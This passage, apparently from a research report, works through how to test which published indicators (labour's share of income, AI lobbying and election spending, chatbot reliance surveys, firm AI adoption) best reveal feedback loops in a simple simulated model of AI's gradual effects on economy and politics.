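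As with the radar measurements of hail, the set that responded most strongly to a parameter was not always the most informative about it. The two sets were the same for only 6 of 24 parameters. For one parameter, which describes how labour supply responds to wages, the most responsive set had a minimum variance eight times that of the most informative set. This was because other parameters had similar effects on the series in the most responsive set.

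Iskrev and Ritto repeated the ranking with different parameter values and with the original version of the model, which has seven types of shock. The best set for the six parameters differed each time.

| Model | Parameter values | Best set for the six parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four shocks | Close to estimates from real data | Consumption, investment, inflation, interest rate |
| Four shocks | Assumed before seeing data | Consumption, wages, hours, interest rate |
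| Seven shocks | Assumed before seeing data | Consumption, wages, hours, inflation |
| Seven shocks | Estimated from real data | Consumption, hours, inflation, interest rate |

In all four cases, the worst set was output, consumption, investment and hours. A ranking of social indicators might likewise be more reliable for deciding which indicators to avoid than which to collect. The rankings also depended on which parameters were targeted. In the third case, the best set for the six parameters ranked 33rd out of 35 on a measure that covered all 24.

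### Automation in a simulated labour market

Among these studies, *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the subject of AI and society. It uses a model of workers moving between 464 US occupations over about 78 years, with a wave of automation after 30 years. The model's three unknown parameters are the rate at which workers lose their jobs, the rate at which employers create vacancies, and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation.

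The researchers ran the model with known parameter values to produce the synthetic data. They trained a neural network on many other simulated histories and used it to estimate the parameters from the synthetic data. The network recovered the true values, and its estimates of the three parameters were only weakly correlated with one another. This suggests that the three parameters could be estimated separately from the data, unlike the coupling and the industry's influence in the invented example.

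The way the researchers summarised the data also affected the result. In a smaller version with ten occupations, they reduced the data to ten standard statistics, including the average, the variance and several measures of correlation over time. This gave much less precise estimates than using summaries that a neural network had learned to make. Published indicators are also summaries, so an indicator could score badly because it discards useful detail in the underlying data.

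Lopes Alves and colleagues used employment, unemployment, vacancies and labour demand together in their estimates, and did not test which series were most useful. They had no real time series for comparison and assumed that the model was correctly calibrated, so this was another identical twin experiment.

*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) proposes judging such models by whether they start from real data about individual people or firms and whether their results follow real history over time. The labour-market model started from US survey data on occupations and job changes, but the researchers did not compare its results over time with real history. They also supplied the wave of automation as an input. The model has none of the couplings between economy and politics that the disempowerment hypothesis depends on, because job losses can't weaken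 workers' political influence and politics can't slow automation.

### Why these problems were easier

Glaciologists and epidemiologists broadly trusted their equations and mainly needed to estimate the parameters. But researchers still disagree about which links to include in a model of AI's effects on society, and whether some of those links reinforce or counteract losses of influence.

Influenza also returns every year. Pei and colleagues could test their networks on nine seasons and soon compare each forecast for the following week with real cases. Society will go through the introduction of advanced AI only once. Comparing countries that adopt it at different speeds could partly make up for this, but they often use the same companies' systems and affect one another through trade and politics.

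The influenza sites also all measured the same thing. Pei and colleagues found that the error in their data depended mostly on the number of laboratory tests, so they could estimate it for each state. Indicators such as lobbying spend, labour's share and reliance on AI have different units and kinds of error. An analyst who misjudged the error in one of them could rank it too high or too low.

In Choi and colleagues' glacier experiment, the friction and the bed stayed constant. Readings twice a year improved the estimates faster than yearly readings, but the difference was small by year 30. A coupling between the economy and politics, by contrast, could change as AI systems and laws change, and old data would then gradually become less useful.

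Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coupling has an initial variance of 1 and that each reading measures it directly with an error variance of 0.25. If the coupling never changes, 30 years of yearly readings leave 0.8% of the initial variance, and twice-yearly readings leave 0.4%. If random changes add a variance of 0.1 each year, the remaining variance levels off at 11.6% with yearly readings and 9.0% with twice-yearly ones. If the readings stopped, the variance would grow by 0.1 a year.

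## What could stand in for the truth when the subject is society?

An OSSE of society needs a nature run whose coupling strengths the analyst knows. Weather agencies take their nature runs from models that forecasters check against real weather every day, but no model of society has passed a comparable test. An analyst can still write a simple model and set its couplings herself. She then has to check whether her ranking of indicators changes when she uses a different model as the truth.

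### A model with three variables

The model below is an illustration, not a published one. It follows three quantities, each measured as the change since a starting year:

- W is the fall in labour's economic weight, meaning how much the economy depends on human work.
- P is the rise in the AI industry's political influence.
- I is the rise in people's reliance on AI for information.

Each year, the three quantities change as follows:

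W(t+1) = W(t) + k_W × [c₁P(t − τ₁) + c₂I(t − τ₂) + b_W A(t) − W(t)] + e_W(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + k_P × [c₃W(t − τ₃) + c₄I(t − τ₄) + b_P A(t) − P(t)] + e_P(t)

I(t+1) = I(t) + k_I × [c₅W(t − τ₅) + c₆P(t − τ₆) + b_I A(t) − I(t)] + e_I(t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- c₁ to c₆ are the coupling strengths. If c₃ is 0.5, a lasting fall of one unit in labour's economic weight eventually adds half a unit to the industry's influence.
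- τ₁ to τ₆ are the delays, in years, before each link takes effect.
- A(t) is AI capability in year t, which the analyst supplies from outside the model. Its direct effects on the three variables are b_W, b_P and b_I.
- k_W, k_P and k_I are speeds of adjustment between 0 and 1. The square bracket is the gap between where a variable is heading and where it is now, and a speed of 0.2 closes a fifth of that gap each year.
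- e_W, e_P and e_I are random shocks, such as a recession or a lobbying scandal.

An increase in W, P or I counts as a loss of influence for ordinary people, so a positive coupling reinforces losses and a negative one counteracts them. Each of the six couplings could plausibly have either sign.

| Coupling | Link | Why it might reinforce losses | Why it might counteract them |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Industry influence to labour | Weaker rules let firms replace workers faster | The industry accepts wage subsidies to prevent unrest |
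| c₂ | Reliance on AI to labour | People who trust AI give it more of their work | Workers who use AI well become more valuable |
| c₃ | Labour to industry influence | Poorer workers can't fund unions and parties | Job losses turn voters against the industry |
| c₄ | Reliance on AI to industry influence | AI answers favour the industry's positions | Heavy users notice errors and demand rules |
| c₅ | Labour to reliance on AI | People replace paid advice with free chatbots | People who lose their jobs to AI avoid it |
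| c₆ | Industry influence to reliance on AI | Schools and public offices make AI the default source | People distrust a source tied to a powerful industry |

Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes a loop made of c₃ and c₁. High inequality weakens democracy through elite influence, corruption and populism, and a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. *Memetic Capture* describes a spiral from culture to politics to the economy and back, which roughly follows c₄, c₁ and c₅. Both accounts are in words, so the analyst has to choose the numbers.

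Supplying AI capability from outside keeps the model simple, but it means politics can't slow AI down. NASA made a similar simplification when it prescribed the sea temperature in its nature run. To study regulation, an analyst would need to add a link from P to A.

### When a loop grows and when it dies out

As in the earlier arithmetic, each trip round a loop multiplies a loss by the product of the loop's couplings, which is c₁ × c₃ for labour and politics. Losses settle if the product is positive but below one, and keep growing if it is one or more. If the product is negative, the loop is balancing, which means it counteracts the original loss. The analyst's choice of units for W and P changes the separate couplings but not their product.

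The model has three loops between pairs of variables and two that pass through all three. If none of the couplings is negative, losses settle only if the products of the couplings around each of the five loops add up to less than 1. Suppose all six couplings are 0.5. Each two-way loop then has a product of 0.25 and each three-way loop a product of 0.125, so the five add up to exactly 1. An analyst who studied only labour and politics would see one weak loop and miss that the whole system had reached the point where losses no longer settle.

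Delays matter most when a loop is balancing. If every coupling is positive, delays make losses grow more slowly but don't affect whether they keep growing. In a balancing loop, a late response can overshoot. Suppose the loop between labour and politics has a product of −2 and both variables close a fifth of their gap each year. Without delays, a disturbance shrinks by about 15% a year. With a delay of four years on each link, voters react to old job losses, and the disturbance returns in swings of about 32 years, each about a third larger than the one before. Swings can grow like this only if the response is stronger than the original push, so a loop with a product between −1 and 0 is stable however long the delays are.

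### Models of trust, delay and dependence

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models a similar feedback between public trust in government AI systems and controversies about them. People adjust their trust in response to their neighbours' trust and recent controversies, and the intensity of controversies depends on past trust and past controversies. The model has an exact test for whether a disturbance dies out, which is a more general version of the loop products above. Only a change in the couplings can make a stable system unstable, so a single scandal can't. High-trust societies can therefore be fragile and low-trust ones stable, so a survey of trust levels alone would not show which societies are stable. Lai and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and they say its parameters still need empirical estimates.

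Cattani (2026), in *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition*, concentrates on delays. Lotka–Volterra equations originally described predators and their prey. Cattani applies them to a society's complexity, informational entropy, pressure, resilience and legitimacy:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(t) × [rᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t − δᵢⱼ)],

where rᵢ is a variable's own growth rate, aᵢⱼ is the effect of variable j on variable i, and δᵢⱼ is the delay. The model adds up the first three variables, subtracts resilience and legitimacy, each with its own weight, and counts society as unstable when the result crosses a threshold. People recognise the instability only after a further delay. Cattani fixes the signs of the links in advance and illustrates the model with numerical scenarios rather than fitting it to data. It would also be hard to simulate indicators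 from this model, because nobody has an agreed measure of a society's entropy.

The closest thing to a formal model of gradual disempowerment comes from Sahoo. Its main variable, C, is an institution's capacity to contest and change an AI system's recommendations:

C(t+1) = C(t) × [1 − 0.08 × D(t) − 0.09 × u(t)].

D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, and u is 1 in years when people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Lower capacity leads to more delegation, which lowers capacity further. Sahoo took the two rates from studies of outsourcing, skill loss and organisational forgetting. With these values, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With lower rates it takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher ones 8 to 12.

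Sahoo's equation contains only losses, so capacity can never rise whatever the rates are, yet Sahoo treats the existence of a point of no return in all three cases as a robust finding. The equation also describes a single institution, and the links between economy, politics and culture appear only in the text.

As a check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He also reports that it fell from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but these must be shares of only the spending he classified, because they imply a total of about $175 billion, far less than the federal budget. The decline fits his account, but it began long before governments could delegate decisions to advanced AI.

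A model of skills has more data behind it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe how people lose abilities when they hand tasks to a machine:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks people delegate. People learn at rate α on the tasks they still do, and forget at rate β on those they delegate. The small number ε allows some relearning even when H is close to 0. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people and when others delegate too. In simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90.

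Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries. They used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and took its values from outside the model, so the data did not test the second equation, on which the sudden collapse depends. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also describes a model with two possible long-run outcomes and a boundary between them. If a model of this kind served as the truth, a coupling could look weak for years and then become strong near the boundary, and an estimation model with constant couplings would miss the change.

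### Models of regime change and collapse

Political change may also come from within politics. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) simulates 2,500 people on a grid. Each person may adopt a neighbour's opinion, with a probability equal to the share of the population that already holds it, but never returns to an opinion held before. New opinions appear slowly. One opinion dominates for a long time, fragments, and then quickly gives way to another, without any economic shock.

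Jochim and Bornholdt compared the model with records of political violence: wars within China from 221 BC to 1929, deadly US riots from 1780 to 2010, and disturbances in Europe. Violence came in clusters in the Chinese and US records, but clustered weakly or not at all in the sparser European ones. In China, violence declined after peaks in roughly a straight line, as in the model. They compared only these general features and did not fit the model to the records or convert its steps into years.

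*Self-organized Collapse of Societies* (2025) makes the opposite assumption about the economy. In its model, unequal wealth triggers unrest, the unrest destroys wealth, and the cycle starts again. The model's time scales compare well with historical data. Structural-demographic theory also includes the economy. According to *Long-term predictive models for mosquito borne diseases* (2024), Turchin and Korotayev use the theory to predict unrest by multiplying measures of how easily the masses can mobilise, how fiercely elites compete, and how distressed the state's finances are. They compared a forecast of rising instability in the 2010s with what happened and found a significant correlation. A forecast made in advance is better evidence than a fit to past data, although many other theories could also explain one decade of rising unrest.

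The HANDY models simulate societal collapse. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* added wealth and inequality to a predator–prey model, with four equations for commoners, elites, natural resources and wealth. In this model, a society can collapse because it exhausts nature or because elites leave too little for commoners. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) adds random shocks to the model, and *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) is a recent extension.

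Karpovich (2023), in *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two*, came close to an OSSE for parameters. She ran HANDY with known parameters, added about 2% noise to its complete output, and used an ensemble method to recover the parameters. In one society with elites, she estimated ten parameters together and recovered most of them to within about 10%. The exception was inequality, which had a true value of 100 but was estimated at 161 and 147 from two different starting guesses. Karpovich suggests that once inequality exceeds about 10, elites take a similar share of the wealth whatever its exact value, so the data barely respond to it. This was an identical twin experiment, which should have made the task easier, yet even full records of population, wealth and resources could not determine the parameter that matters most to politics.

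Karpovich also fitted a larger version, HANDY2, to historical figures on population and energy use. It is the best-grounded collapse model here, but those data don't cover AI or political influence. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, use a model with four stocks: resources, the economy, bureaucracy and pollution. They did not intend the model to describe any particular society.

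HANDY and Cattani's model both derive from predator–prey equations, and Bardi and colleagues note that a two-stock version of their own model becomes a predator–prey model if resources can regrow. Agreement among the three models would therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Truths with zero or balancing couplings

An analyst who believes in the spiral could easily build it into every nature run, so she needs some runs in which all six couplings are zero. In these runs, AI capability may still push W, P and I up together. If each rises by one unit a year, an analyst who forgot about AI capability would conclude that every unit labour loses gives the industry another unit of influence. A set of indicators that leads to this conclusion when the true coupling is zero would raise false alarms in reality.

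Even AI's direct effect on labour could be zero or favourable. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share only if AI and workers replace each other easily. If they replace each other less easily, labour's share rises, and in a case between the two it doesn't change. In the simulations of *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), labour's share can collapse when capital is very abundant, but it can also stabilise or rise.

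The case for balancing couplings rests on how people and institutions respond. Besides giving examples of worker resistance, Jedlička notes that people respond to what they expect AI to do, so conflict could start before job losses do. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier machine-breakers. He expects the European Union to absorb job losses better than the United States because their institutions differ. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, which would weaken the balancing response.

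*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, gives another reason to expect an early response. It argues that workers lose economic power when an algorithm monitors them or a model overrides their judgement, well before they lose their jobs. In the three-variable model, this would make b_P negative, because AI capability would provoke opposition directly.

Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that institutions learn from repeated crises. After banks began to fail in 1930, the US government took 816 days to introduce a system-wide guarantee for deposits. It took 18 days in 2008 and 2 days in 2023. Governments can also offset unequal incomes. Before taxes and benefits, the United States and Finland have almost the same inequality, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512 on a scale from 0 to 1. After taxes and benefits, the coefficients are 0.395 and 0.273. A nature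 run based on this account would have balancing couplings that become faster and stronger with each crisis.

Ova's theory also contains reasons to doubt that the balance would hold. Elites in the theory redistribute only as much as they must to prevent a revolution, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would let states ignore such threats. Ova also argues that people revolt only after a sharp break in living standards and get used to the new level within about four to nine years, so a slow decline might never provoke them. Personalised media make protest harder to coordinate in Ova's model, because people can't see how many others share their grievance. Greater reliance on AI could have the same effect, in which case c₃ would depend on I instead of being constant.

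### Testing every ranking against several truths

None of these published models could serve unchanged, because each lacks at least one of the three variables. The analyst could instead build their mechanisms into versions of the three-variable model. This might give five families:

1. the linear equations above
2. a version with a tipping point in reliance on AI
3. a predator–prey version
4. a version in which institutions learn and push back
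5. a version in which political regimes change without any influence from the economy

She would generate synthetic indicators from each family and estimate the couplings with a different family, extending the role swap in the study of the MAGIC satellites. The fifth family can supply a truth but can't estimate a link from the economy to politics, because it doesn't include one. Five truths and four estimation models make 16 pairings, after leaving out the four that use the same family for both. Each family should also appear with several sets of couplings, including zeros.

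The model families may have no parameter that means the same thing in all of them, so the analyst can define the target as a response instead. She runs the simulated truth twice with identical random shocks, adds a lasting one-unit fall in labour's economic weight to one run, and records how much the industry's influence differs between the runs ten years later. Every estimation model can predict this difference. She then scores each set of indicators by how much it reduces the error in that prediction. The reduction in the estimation model's own variance would be a poor score, because a wrong model's variance can shrink while its predictions move away from the truth.

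If adding lobbying data to labour's share gives a smaller error than adding data on reliance in all 16 pairings, that ranking holds. If it does so in only nine, the choice depends on a disputed theory of society, and averaging the scores would hide that dependence. As with Iskrev and Ritto's macroeconomic data, the design might be better at ruling indicators out than at finding the best one.

### What a run should reproduce first

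Before using a family as the truth, the analyst should check that it can reproduce patterns from the past. Existing research suggests several:

- The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Most of this happened before modern AI, so a run that blames AI for the whole decline is wrong.
- Wages can rise while labour's share falls.
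- Countries with similar incomes before tax can redistribute very different amounts.
- Political violence comes in clusters in some countries.

A run that starts today should also match present conditions. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), for example, cites a US labour share of 54.1% and a survey in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. The analyst should keep some patterns out of the tuning to test the model, because a flexible model can match any pattern she tunes it to fit.

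Data from the AI era will be scarce for a long time. Ten years of annual figures for three indicators give 30 numbers. The three-variable model has 21 unknowns: six couplings, six delays, three speeds of adjustment, three direct effects of AI and three shock variances. Starting values and measurement errors bring the total to 27.

The 30 numbers also contain less information than 30 independent ones, because slow variables change little from year to year. If a variable fluctuates around a fixed level and closes a fifth of its gap to that level each year, ten exact annual readings determine the level only as well as 1.84 independent readings would. Quarterly readings over the same ten years would raise this only to 1.86, because the variable changes just as slowly however often it is measured. More frequent surveys can still average out measurement errors.

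Comparing countries helps more. When Park and colleagues used only the average score of wealthy countries, they had seven data points between 2003 and 2022, and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted about equally well. With 102 points from 15 countries, the range narrowed to between 0.008 and 0.038. Internet adoption ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden, and this variation let the researchers separate learning from forgetting.

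Their method assumes that the learning and forgetting rates are the same everywhere. The same assumption would be risky for political couplings, since Finland and the United States respond differently to similar market incomes. If the analyst lets every coupling vary freely by country, each new country adds six unknowns along with its data. A compromise is to assume that the couplings vary around a common average and to estimate how widely they vary. Some nature runs should then use couplings that differ between countries, to test whether the compromise works.

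## What would each candidate indicator measure, and how well?

No agency publishes the three variables in the model above, so the analyst can simulate only the figures that agencies do publish. For each indicator, she needs a publication schedule, an error size, and an observation operator that turns a hidden variable into the published figure.

She also has to know whether the indicator describes a coupling's driver, its outcome or the link between them. In the coupling from labour to politics, the driver is the fall in labour's economic weight (W) and the outcome is the rise in the AI industry's political influence (P). Data on only one can't show how strongly politics responds to labour. In the coupling from politics to labour, the roles swap. A few indicators, such as how much a government depends on its citizens' work, describe the link itself.

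If two definitions of labour's share always give figures three points apart, the gap disappears when the analyst looks at changes. Errors that drift over time do the most harm, because they look like a real trend.

### Labour's share of income

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the quarterly series began in 1947. The agency released the figure five weeks after the quarter ended. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports the revised figure of 52.8%, down from 63.9% in early 2000.

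The previous quarter's revision was larger, from a first estimate of 54.1% (Indeed Hiring Lab) to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026). Together, the two revisions suggest that a first estimate is typically off by about 0.3 points.

Labour's share also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. Over the five quarters to September 2026, the growth rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series imply quarterly changes ranging from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.2 points. These changes vary by about 0.4 points around their average. If the analyst treats this variation as noise independent of the revisions, the total error is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 points.

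The simplest observation operator is

published share = share in the starting year − W + error,

where one unit of W is one percentage point of labour's share. But W stands for how much the economy depends on human work, and labour's share can fall while that dependence stays the same. In the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.3%, while the prices businesses received for their output rose at 7.0%. Labour's share fell because prices outpaced labour costs, which could happen without any AI. If a price surge or recession depresses the share for several years, averaging more quarters won't remove the error. The record since 1947 is useful here, because it can show how large such swings were before modern AI.

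The definition also leaves out some effects AI might have. The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of US output, so it would miss the replacement of civil servants. The agency can't observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so it assumes the same hourly pay as for employees in the same sector. If AI halved freelance translators' hourly earnings but left their hours unchanged, the published share would still count the same pay for them.

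Another official measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 with a figure below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A constant offset can represent the difference in level between the two measures, but not a disagreement about the trend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the US labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 11 points since 2000. The analyst should therefore run some simulations in which the gap between the published share and the true one drifts by a few tenths of a point a year.

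### Lobbying and election spending

US lobbyists disclose their spending every quarter, and the figures appear about three weeks after the quarter ends. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. This was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

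The 23% increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives figures for the same companies and quarter that total only $4.4 million. One count may include fees to outside lobbying firms that the other leaves out. Mehlman Consulting puts such fees at $490,000 for Anthropic in the first quarter. If the two counts have independent errors of the same size, the gap suggests a typical error of about 25% in each. Using one count throughout would avoid much of this error.

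The total depends even more on whose spending the analyst counts. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), although companies like Meta also lobby on subjects other than AI. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) counts $20 million in the first quarter for 11 technology companies and their trade associations. The widest count, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, covers what all clients paid lobbying firms for work related to AI. They paid $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, about as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent between January 2024 and September 2026.

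The European Union's transparency register is slower and coarser because organisations report their lobbying costs once a year, usually as a range. A range of €1 million to €1.25 million would add a typical error of about 6% even if every organisation reported honestly.

Election spending is a separate indicator. In the United States, much of it passes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The first big AI super PAC started in August 2025, so the record covers only one election. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* uses filings up to 11 November 2026, only eight days after the vote. By its count, groups that favour lighter AI regulation spent $36.0 million on candidates, and groups that favour stronger regulation spent $26.8 million.

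The analyst has to choose between the sum of these figures, $62.8 million, and their difference, $9.2 million. AI companies are on both sides. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president and investors funded the largest network, which wants lighter rules, while the donors to its rival include Anthropic's chief executive. The sum is the better choice if P means the influence of AI companies in general, and the difference is better if P means their ability to prevent regulation.

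Donations give a much larger figure than spending. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to allied super PACs and other political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups don't disclose their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats Sledge's finding that the largest network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes the money harder to trace. Given this wide range, assuming an error of a factor of two seems reasonable.

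### Does spending measure influence?

Even an exact record of spending would measure only how hard companies are trying, not whether they succeed. The two AI networks spent $21.3 million on a single primary in New York, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, even though PaidForPolitics counts more spending for him ($15.0 million) than against him ($8.2 million).

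The pattern was similar in November. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs together spent $250 million. Their candidates won in safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Win rates are therefore a poor correction for the spending figures. A committee can raise its win rate by supporting candidates in safe seats, and Sledge reports that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

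Companies may also spend more because they are losing influence. The lobbying increase in the third quarter came as AI and data centres faced criticism from across the political spectrum. A more realistic observation operator would be

log(spending) = a + b × P + d × T + error,

where T is the threat of regulation, and a, b and d are constants. The logarithm makes a rise from $2 million to $4 million count the same as one from $4 million to $8 million.

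T is a nuisance parameter that makes it much harder to estimate the coupling from labour to politics. Job losses could weaken unions and parties, which would give the industry more influence and raise P, or they could turn voters against the industry, which would lower P but raise T. Lobbying spend could rise in both cases, so it might not even show whether the coupling is positive or negative.

Lobbying data would then be much less useful than in the invented three-indicator example, where they had an error variance of 0.25 and adding them to labour's share removed another 24.5% of the coupling's variance. With an error variance of 4, they would remove only another 4.3%.

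Election spending might help to separate influence (P) from the threat of regulation (T). Sledge attributes the networks' retreat from contested races to the public backlash, so the threat of regulation may have reduced spending on those races while increasing lobbying. If that pattern held generally, a rise in both election spending and lobbying would suggest more influence, and a rise in lobbying alone would suggest a greater threat. One election is too little evidence to rely on this.

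A record of government decisions would measure the AI industry's influence more directly. The Project On Government Oversight cites a tally of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half aimed at mitigating harms. An analyst could count how many such bills pass and assess how much the industry weakens them. But if about three passed in a typical year, chance alone would change the count by one or two. Somebody would also have to judge how much each amendment mattered.

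### Reliance on AI for information

The best regular source on chatbots and news is the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The university says the 2026 edition, the fifteenth, surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 countries and territories, about 2,000 in each. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

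Both figures are imperfect measures of I, the rise in people's reliance on AI. Weekly use overstates reliance, because chatbots are most popular with people who already follow the news closely and could probably manage without one. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use them, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The 1% figure is a closer measure of reliance, but it covers only news, and people also ask chatbots about health, money and the law.

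The survey also asks users why they choose chatbots, and 24% say a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. If the institute asked everyone that question, the answers might measure reliance better than weekly use does.

The figures could also become a less accurate measure of reliance on AI over time, because they cover standalone chatbots and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. If more reading moves to these summaries, chatbot use could level off while reliance keeps rising. Respondents may also misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds best, which the institute warns about for its questions on whether people click through to the original articles.

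The operator needs a curve, because a share can't exceed 100%. A common choice is

share = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bI)),

which rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. On this curve, a rise from 7% to 10% takes the same increase in I as a rise from 50% to 60%. An analyst who assumed a straight line would underestimate how much had changed while few people used chatbots.

All the indicators must also describe the same society. The growth in chatbot use for news came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Combining the global rise of 3 points with the fall in the US labour share would therefore link two trends that happened in different places. An analyst can check the US figure against the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults, but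 should not join two surveys with different questions into one series.

### What a survey of 2,000 people can detect

The typical sampling error of a percentage is

√[p × (1 − p) / n],

where p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number of people asked. With 2,000 people and a share of 10%, the error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points. For 7% it is 0.57 points. The error in the difference between two yearly surveys is √(0.67² + 0.57²), or 0.88 points.

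If chatbot use in a country rose by 3 points, matching the global average, the change would therefore be 3.4 times as large as the error and very unlikely to be due to chance. A 1-point rise would be barely larger than the error. It would take about three yearly surveys for a steady rise of 1 point a year to reach twice its error.

Measurement error lowers an indicator's score by multiplying the variance reduction by var(y) / [var(y) + R], as in the earlier formula. If the yearly change has a standard deviation of 3 points across the model's runs, this factor is 9 / (9 + 0.78), or 92%, and a larger survey would hardly help. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the factor is 56%, and surveying 8,000 people instead of 2,000 would raise it to 84%.

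Rarer answers are harder to track. If 1% of people call AI their main source of news, a survey of 2,000 contains only 20 of them. If that share rose to 1.5%, the number of such people would have grown by half, but the rise would be just 1.4 times its standard error. Small groups are also hard to track. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group, but if a national sample includes 250 people from that group, the estimate is typically off by 2.4 points.

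A question about general use would give a much clearer signal. The Reuters Institute's earlier work found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six countries between 2024 and 2025. With 2,000 people in each survey, that rise would be almost 12 times its standard error. But general use includes people who make pictures or tidy up emails, so it is probably less closely related to reliance on AI for information, and that weaker link could cancel out the gain in precision.

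These calculations assume a random sample. People who join online survey panels may use chatbots more than others do, and surveying more of them would not correct that. If this bias stays constant, it affects the estimated level of chatbot use but hardly affects the estimated yearly change.

### How much AI the economy uses

Two candidates would measure AI itself, which the model represents as AI capability (A). They would help the analyst avoid mistaking AI's direct effects for couplings, although they don't describe either end of a coupling.

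AI's share of gross domestic product is one of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, but it is not yet a standard official statistic. Campaign Legal Center cites revenue of about $41 billion for the American AI market in 2025 and says that by some measures it has already passed $100 billion in 2026. Since the US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, these figures equal about 0.1% and 0.3% of output. They may rely on different definitions, so we can't tell how much of the increase is growth.

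Revenue is also a poor substitute for AI's share of output. Suppose an AI company earns $10 and pays $6 of it to a data centre. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $16, although customers bought only $10 worth of services. Revenue can also understate AI's share. If a bank uses AI to process loans, the value appears as the bank's output, and no AI company's revenue includes it. Until statisticians agree on a method, the error is at least a factor of two.

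Surveys of firms are more developed. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI every two weeks since 2023, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks once a year. The samples are large, so sampling error is small, but the results depend heavily on how adoption is defined. If 10% of firms use AI and those firms employ half the workforce, the adoption rate is 10% when counted by firms and 50% when weighted by employment. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated its whole customer service. An error of 5 percentage points seems a fair starting assumption, with a possible jump whenever an agency changes the question.

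AI capability affects labour's economic weight through firms' use of AI. Capability can rise for years before firms change how they work, and the survey would show when they do. This could help the analyst separate the direct effect of AI on labour from the effect of weaker regulation, which the model represents as the coupling from politics to labour.

### Content made by AI and decisions drafted by AI

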